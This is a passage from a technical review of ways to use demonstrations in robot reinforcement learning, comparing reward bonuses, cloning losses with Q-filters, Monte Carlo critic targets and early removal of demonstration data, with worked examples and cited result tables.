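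The limit also ties the size of the bonus to the length of the window. At γ = 0.96 and R = 100, it allows a bonus of 17.7 for a window of 5 steps, 7.9 for 10 steps and 3.2 for 20. Longer routes increase the return only when b is above 4, so a bonus within the limit for a 20-step window doesn't favor them, even without decay. In general, the limit keeps b below (1 − γ)R whenever γᴸ is less than one half. This requires a window of at least 17 steps at γ = 0.96 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. However, a longer window requires a smaller bonus per step, and in the 2021 experiments a bonus of 1 was too small to help.

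### Demonstrations from a planner and from a trained agent

The RLBench demonstrations came from a motion planner, and the Meta-World demonstrations came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. With planner demonstrations, the bonus raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points over the baseline, and the cloning loss raised it by about 12. With demonstrations from the trained agent, the bonus added 9 points and the cloning loss added 16.

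One plausible reason is that a trained agent's actions are easy for another network to copy, because they come from a neural network that responds similarly to similar states. A planner works out each path separately and may go around the same spot on different sides. A network that copies two such paths by averaging them can produce a movement that follows neither. A bonus doesn't force the agent to average them, because the critic can learn that both paths lead to the ball.

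The comparison can't establish this, because the simulator, the arm and the tasks changed along with the demonstrator. Testing both kinds of demonstration on the same task would separate these factors.

The switch task comes closest to a test with suboptimal demonstrations. In 2022, Bujalance and Moutarde suggested that the bonus helped so little on this task because the planner often struggled to find the shortest path. In the 2023 table, the same task shows the largest gain, from 40% to 90%. By then, the bonus faded during training and covered only the last steps of each demonstration, so early detours no longer earned a bonus. This could explain only part of the improvement, since the n-step loss did just as well in 2023 without any bonus.

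### Unmeasured effects and small samples

The studies measure success rates and training time. They don't report the quantities that would reveal over-reliance, which are how many steps the trained arm took, its discounted return and how far its movements were from the demonstrations. An arm that waits next to the ball to collect more bonus before touching it still counts as fully successful. An experimenter could check for this by comparing the number of steps taken by the planner, an agent trained with the bonus and an agent trained without it, using the same ball positions for all three.

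Averages over three runs can also hide very different outcomes. The baseline's 60% on the button task could mean that all three agents succeeded 60% of the time, or that two succeeded 90% of the time and one never succeeded. If the bonus had no effect, all three runs with it would still beat all three without it one time in 20 by chance. With four runs each, this would happen one time in 70.

Agreement across tasks makes up for some of this. The decaying bonus did better than the baseline in success or speed on five of the eight tasks, and worse on none. If the bonus had no effect, all five differences would favour it only one time in 32. This is fairly good evidence that the decaying bonus helps an agent learn from stored demonstrations on simple simulated tasks. The evidence that a large permanent bonus makes training worse comes only from the reaching task, and neither study tests whether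 such a bonus makes an agent copy a poor route.

### Later tests, 2024 to 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of SACR2 or STIR2, or a test of either bonus on a real robot. In *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2024) drew on the SACR2 paper's list of methods but adopted only the demonstration buffer, not the bonus. Their agent learns from a single demonstration, which they split into a series of intermediate goals, and 20% of each training batch comes from that demonstration. They found that this simple buffer was enough to guide the agent.

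The closest later experiment is in *Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Their method, AC3, outputs 16 movements at a time. Every 16 steps, it adds a fixed bonus of 0.1 if the robot's state is close to a demonstrated one, whether or not the attempt later succeeds. The task reward is 1. Yang and colleagues varied the bonus on two simulated tasks, moving a plate with two arms and opening an oven, with three runs each. The bonus of 0.1 gave a clear advantage on the plate task and decent results on the oven task. When they raised it to match the task reward, the Q-values exploded and the policy failed.

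A short calculation shows how different these two settings are. With their γ of 0.99, a robot that stays near a demonstrated state forever collects

a / (1 − 0.99¹⁶) = 6.7a

where a is the bonus. At a = 0.1 this comes to 0.67, which is less than the reward of 1 for finishing. At a = 1 it comes to 6.7, so the best policy is never to finish. The threshold is about 0.15, and the value that worked was just below it.

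Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent learned to exploit the bonus instead of doing the task. This is better evidence for objective bias than anything in the SACR2 and STIR2 experiments, because the combined reward does favour failure. But it isn't conclusive, because exploding Q-values are a sign of unstable training, and AC3 had the same problem on harder tasks with the normal bonus when its critic used one-step targets. AC3 also uses a behaviour cloning loss and trains its actor only on successful episodes, so the test doesn't show what the bonus would do alone.

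Work on real robots has moved towards learned rewards. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a discriminator to distinguish the agent's successful episodes from its failed ones, and add a reward for steps that look more like the successes. They tested this on a real arm that had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. Starting from a policy already trained on a large set of robot recordings, the agent reached over 80% success on all three tasks. When rewarded only for success, it did not improve on the first two.

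Their simulated experiments also show how label bias can affect learning. In one test with a soda can, Tsao and colleagues deliberately put some successful episodes among the discriminator's examples of failure. The more they added, the more slowly the agent learned. SACR2 without relabelling has a similar fault, because it gives the agent's own successes the same zero reward as its failures. But when the agent learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations, GAIL performed just as well as their method, even though it counts everything the agent does as a negative example. Tsao and colleagues think this is because the agent had almost no successes to mislabel at first.

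They also prove that, in a deterministic environment, their reward preserves the policy most likely to succeed within the time limit. This doesn't rule out a preference for slow routes. Like the SACR2 and STIR2 studies, their experiments measure success rates and training time, which would not reveal such a preference.

*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit on real Franka arms. Its method, DEG, generates an example of success for each episode and rewards the agent for following it. Adding this reward to a success reward made learning more efficient and reduced how often people had to intervene, compared with the success reward alone. Xu and colleagues' progress reward also worked on a real arm. They chose a potential-based reward to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing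 the intended task. None of these real-robot experiments includes a fixed demonstration bonus for comparison.

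## Using demonstrations without changing the reward

If a designer stores demonstrations with only the task reward they earned, the 50-step route to the ball is still worth 61 and the 20-step route is still worth 83. There is no label bias either, because identical transitions carry identical rewards. An agent can still rely too much on the demonstrations if training ends before it finds something better. Most of these methods also change the actor's loss or the critic's targets, which can alter what the agent learns even though the reward stays the same.

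### Sampling demonstrations more often

Vecerik and colleagues call their algorithm DDPGfD (DDPG from demonstrations). For each task, they recorded 100 human demonstrations of about 25 steps. DDPGfD keeps every transition forever and samples each one with a probability proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.3. Transitions with large critic errors get a high priority, and demonstrated transitions have a constant added to theirs. Because the power is small, multiplying a transition's priority by ten only doubles its chance of selection.

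Sampling demonstrations more often could bias the critic towards them. DDPGfD prevents this by giving frequently sampled transitions less weight in each update. A transition that is sampled twice as often counts half as much each time, so the average update is the same as with uniform sampling. The demonstrations' share of that average shrinks as the agent practises. After 100,000 steps of practice, 2,500 demonstrated steps make up 2.4% of the buffer.

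The critic also trains on n-step returns, as in the SACR2 experiments. In the earlier four-step demonstration, a three-step return carries the final reward back to step 2 in one pass and to step 1 in the next. But n-step targets are computed as if the agent will repeat the demonstrator's next n actions, so a good move gets too low a value if the demonstrator wandered afterward. DDPGfD therefore mixes n-step and one-step targets.

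On four simulated insertion tasks, with 64 trials each, DDPGfD with a sparse reward beat plain DDPG, even when DDPG had a hand-tuned distance reward. This included fitting a computer drive, for which the demonstrations were relatively poor. The agents' insertions took roughly 6 to 12 steps instead of the demonstrator's 25, which shows that permanently storing demonstrations doesn't tie an agent to the demonstrator's pace. It is weaker evidence that the agent can find a different route, because moving faster along the same path would also save steps.

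### A cloning loss with a filter

Nair and colleagues added a behaviour cloning loss to DDPG. Their actor maximises

λ₁Q(s, π(s)) − λ₂(π(s) − a_d)²

where π(s) is the actor's action and a_d is the demonstrated one. The second term applies only to demonstrated states, of which each batch contains 128, alongside 1,024 transitions from the agent's own buffer. A rule called the Q-filter drops this term wherever the critic gives the agent's action a value at least as high as the demonstrated one's. Some training episodes also start from a random point in a demonstration. The method also uses hindsight relabelling, as D-Shape does.

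The method was tested on stacking blocks with a simulated arm, using 100 human demonstrations. The sparse reward was given only when all blocks were in place, while the "step" reward increased with each correctly placed block.

| Blocks and reward | Cloning loss and filter | With restarts | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% | 0% |
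| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

Each figure is the median of the runs' best success rates. There were five runs for three blocks, two for four or five blocks, and only one for six. Switching from cloning to reinforcement learning failed because the untrained critic's errors destroyed the cloned policy almost immediately.

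Without the cloning loss, but with the demonstrations still in the buffer, the agent learned about half as fast with three blocks. With four blocks and the step reward, it added one block and then stopped, since adding another risked knocking over the tower. Here the agent relied too little on the demonstrations. Restarts helped with the tallest towers but lowered success with three blocks. Nair and colleagues note that they bias the data towards later states and inflate the Q-values.

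The clearest sign that the agent exceeded the demonstrator comes from another task, in which the arm slides a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the agent learned the task twice as fast as with hindsight relabelling alone.

### How the filter removes the bias

Without the filter, a cloning loss creates objective bias even though the reward is unchanged. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, the best action is 0.8 and the demonstrated one is 0.2. If the Q-value falls by c(a − 0.8)² away from the best action, the actor settles at

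a = (0.8λ₁c + 0.2λ₂) / (λ₁c + λ₂)

With equal weights on the two terms, this is 0.5. If the cloning term has a tenth of the weight, it is about 0.75. It does not reach 0.8 at any positive cloning weight, which fits Nair and colleagues' remark that an unfiltered loss prevents the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations.

If the filter is added and the agent starts at 0, the demonstrated action is better than the agent's, so both terms push the agent upwards. Once the agent passes 0.2, its own action is better and the cloning term disappears. The Q-value alone then moves it to 0.8.

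This works only if the critic ranks the two actions correctly. Early in training, the only successes in the buffer may be demonstrations, so the critic's estimates may peak at 0.2. The filter then keeps the cloning term on, and the agent settles at 0.2 because that action both matches the demonstrations and has the highest estimated value. It can leave only if exploration finds a success near 0.8 and corrects the critic. The critic can also overrate an untried action, which makes the filter switch off the cloning term for a useful demonstration.

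Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace the on-off decision with a gradual one. They train ten critics and use the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. One version weights the cloning loss by the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p = Φ( (mean Q of demonstrated action − mean Q of agent's action) / √(σ_d² + σ²) )

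Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential, and σ_d and σ are the standard deviations of the two sets of estimates. If the demonstrated action's estimated value is higher by 0.5 and the standard deviations are 3 and 4, the weight is 0.54, whereas the Q-filter would give 1. If the standard deviations fall to 0.3 and 0.4, the weight rises to 0.84. A second version bases the weight on the size of the difference relative to the uncertainty, and gives no weight to a demonstrated action whose estimated value is lower.

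The table shows success rates after 1 million steps, or 10 million for stacking, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the second version. RLPD draws half of each batch from demonstrations and has no cloning loss.

| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter, ten critics | RLPD | Gradual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 79% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Pick and place | 61% | 69% | 64% | 89% |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 14% | 6% | 92% |
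| Stack three blocks | 5% | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| Turn a block in a robot hand | 76% | 86% | 2% | 83% |

The second column also uses ten critics, so the large gain on stacking two blocks probably comes from the gradual weights. The demonstrations succeeded at most 86% of the time on the tasks other than stacking, so the agents beat their demonstrators at pushing and at pick and place. The stacking demonstrations always succeeded, and the agents did not match that success rate within 10 million steps.

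Zhu and colleagues prove that the weight on a suboptimal demonstrated action eventually falls to zero, but they assume that the critics converge to the true optimal values. That assumption fails in the example where the agent settles at 0.2.

### Tests with deliberately poor demonstrations

Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) tested the filter more severely in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated arm learned to reach a cube past a small obstacle, then had to retrain after a larger obstacle replaced the small one. The dense reward function rewarded progress towards the cube, so the agent could learn without demonstrations.

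Their alternative trains a second actor purely by cloning and adds no cloning loss to the main actor. To calculate the critic's target, the algorithm estimates the value of following each actor from the next state, then gives the higher value a weight of 0.8 and the lower a weight of 0.2. If the main actor's action is worth 100 and the cloned actor's is worth 60, the target uses 92. This still slightly favours states where the cloned actor does well, but nothing pulls the main actor directly towards demonstrated actions.

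The table gives the success rates of the final policies, averaged over six runs. The last column covers two variants of the target.

| Demonstrations | Cloning loss | With Q-filter | Separate cloned actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, from a trained policy | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Poor, from a trained policy acting randomly | 0% | 17% | 83–100% |
| Human, reaching the cube | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Human, stopping short of it | 17% | 0% | 83–100% |

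Without demonstrations, the agent succeeded 100% of the time, so poor demonstrations with a cloning loss were worse than none. The filter did not prevent this. The agent may have relied too heavily on the demonstrations, but training also became unstable. With the human demonstrations that stopped short, the critic's error exploded in 10 of the 12 runs with a cloning loss. The methods with that loss also drew half of each batch from the demonstrations, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In another scene, where the obstacle was a tall box, the order reversed. The plain cloning loss reached 100% success, while the separate actor reached 17%, the same as training without demonstrations.

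In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) let the agent act through either its own policy or a reference policy trained on the demonstrations. The algorithm compares the reference policy's average Q-value on demonstrated states with the agent's average on states from the replay buffer, and uses the policy with the higher average. In a sparse-reward drawer-opening task, this selection rule raised the average return from 683 to 2,475, and replacing TD3 with SAC raised it to 3,053.

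They then degraded the demonstrations, either by making half of the data random or by adding noise to the expert's actions. With a reference policy trained by offline reinforcement learning instead of plain cloning, the agent reached a similar return with both datasets. This shows some robustness, but the test covers one task with two runs, and they report no return for the demonstrator. The selection rule could also favour the reference policy for the wrong reason, since demonstrated states may have higher values only because they are closer to success.

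### Raising the critic's targets

Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave both the reward and the actor's loss unchanged. Their method, MCAC, gives the critic the larger of two targets:

target = max(r + γQ(s′, a′), discounted return recorded from this step onwards)

The recorded return is called a Monte Carlo estimate. For the 50-step demonstration, it immediately gives the first action a target of 61, so the reward doesn't have to pass back step by step. If the agent later finds the 20-step route, that route gets a target of 83 and becomes the better choice.

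In an environment without randomness, no recorded return can exceed the best achievable value, so this rule by itself doesn't change which policy is best. With randomness, a lucky return can exceed that value and make a worse action look better. Suppose an action leads to a final step that succeeds one time in ten and gives a reward of 100 when it does. The action is worth 9.9 at γ = 0.99. Recorded successes give a target of 99 and recorded failures give at least 9.9, so the average target is at least 18.8. The agent would then prefer this action to a reliable alternative worth 15.

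Wilcox and colleagues tested MCAC on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each and the same demonstrations in every agent's buffer. Most of the demonstrators were deliberately suboptimal. In one task, the demonstrator pushed three blocks slowly and backed far away after each one. With MCAC, both SAC and TD3 learned faster on all five tasks and matched or outperformed the demonstrators. Without it, they made no progress on navigating through a gap or lifting a block. MCAC also helped on three of the five tasks when added to a version of Nair and colleagues' method that left out restarts and hindsight relabelling.

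Demonstration quality still mattered. When Wilcox and colleagues made the navigation demonstrator take some random actions, performance dropped significantly at most noise levels, while reducing the number of demonstrations did much less harm. They also warn that MCAC can overestimate Q-values when rewards are dense.

Basiri Azad and Boedecker's Q-learning method, which writes demonstrated returns into the Q-values, works on a similar principle. They tested it on a grid of ice with holes, where an untrained agent picks a wrong action about 75% of the time. One demonstration cut this to 59% on the easy grid, 26% on the medium one and 38% on the hard one, before any practice. With 10 demonstrations, their agent also learned two continuous tasks with sparse rewards on which TD3 failed. Demonstrations from a partly trained agent slowed learning on one task and slightly lowered the final score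 on the other. They don't report whether the agent outperformed these demonstrators, or by how much.

### Removing the demonstrations during training

A designer can also withdraw the demonstrations themselves. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid and a four-legged robot with an arm to move boxes and tyres. The demonstrations came from a planner that simulates many random movements and picks the best. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal and 200 if it crashes. An agent that never reaches the goal loses a discounted total of only 100 at γ = 0.99, so it can't improve its return by crashing.

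At first, half of the training data comes from the planner. Once the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the algorithm removes all the planner's data. The agents reached success rates near 100% in simulation and finished every task faster than the planner on average, by more than 50% on some. On the real four-legged robot, they succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts across four tasks. Without the planner's data, agents failed to learn the complex tasks.

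Schuck and colleagues also varied the success rate at which they removed the data, with five runs per setting. On every task except simple reaching, removing the data too late slowed learning sharply. On box pushing, agents with a 50% threshold improved slowly until they reached it, then rapidly once the data was removed. On both tyre tasks, agents with a threshold of 50% or more did not converge before training ended.

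This is strong evidence that demonstrations can hold an agent back even with the right reward and no cloning loss. But it isn't clear that the agents were copying the planner, because the stored demonstrations all succeeded and a faithful copy should have succeeded more often. Schuck and colleagues think the planner's data was too different from the agent's behaviour to help with fine adjustments. In a separate test, learning failed completely when the data mixed several ways of moving the tyre.

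They also say that their agents improve on the planner's strategy but aren't expected to discover a fundamentally different one. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may show the same kind of local improvement on a real robot. From one inefficient 99-step demonstration of inserting a plug, the agent learned a policy that succeeded in all 50 attempts and took 54 steps in the attempt shown.

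Removing the data early isn't always best. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes agents that train on stored data first and then practise. Without a further penalty for overrating unfamiliar actions, agents that kept the stored data reached an average success rate of 85% across four tasks, compared with 67% for those that dropped it. These agents already had a trained policy to lose, whereas Schuck and colleagues' agents started from scratch. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) instead gradually reduces the share of old data from half to zero. Keeping data from just a few earlier trials improved performance on all its tasks.

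### Comparison with a reward bonus

The methods differ in whether they can change the best policy and in what the designer has to choose:

| Method | Can it change the best policy? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the buffer | No | Their share of each batch, when to remove them |
| Cloning loss | Yes, at any fixed weight, if the demonstrated action is suboptimal | Weight of the loss |
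| Cloning loss with a filter | Not if the critic is accurate | Weight of the loss |
| MCAC | Yes, but only if outcomes are random | None added |
| Fixed reward bonus | Yes, above a threshold that depends on the task | Size of the bonus, which steps receive it |

A small enough bonus can be harmless, but an unfiltered cloning loss is not completely safe at any weight. The filter can remove the cloning loss in individual states, whereas a fixed bonus stays until the designer reduces it. The influence of a cloning loss also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies the task reward by ten without changing λ₁ or λ₂, the Q-values grow tenfold and the cloning term has a tenth of its former influence.

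None of these methods is clearly faster than the others. In Bujalance and Moutarde's tests, the decaying bonus never beat the better of the n-step and cloning losses. One practical advantage of a bonus is that it can reward closeness to demonstrated states even when the demonstrator's actions are unknown. A cloning loss or an ordinary replay buffer needs those actions.
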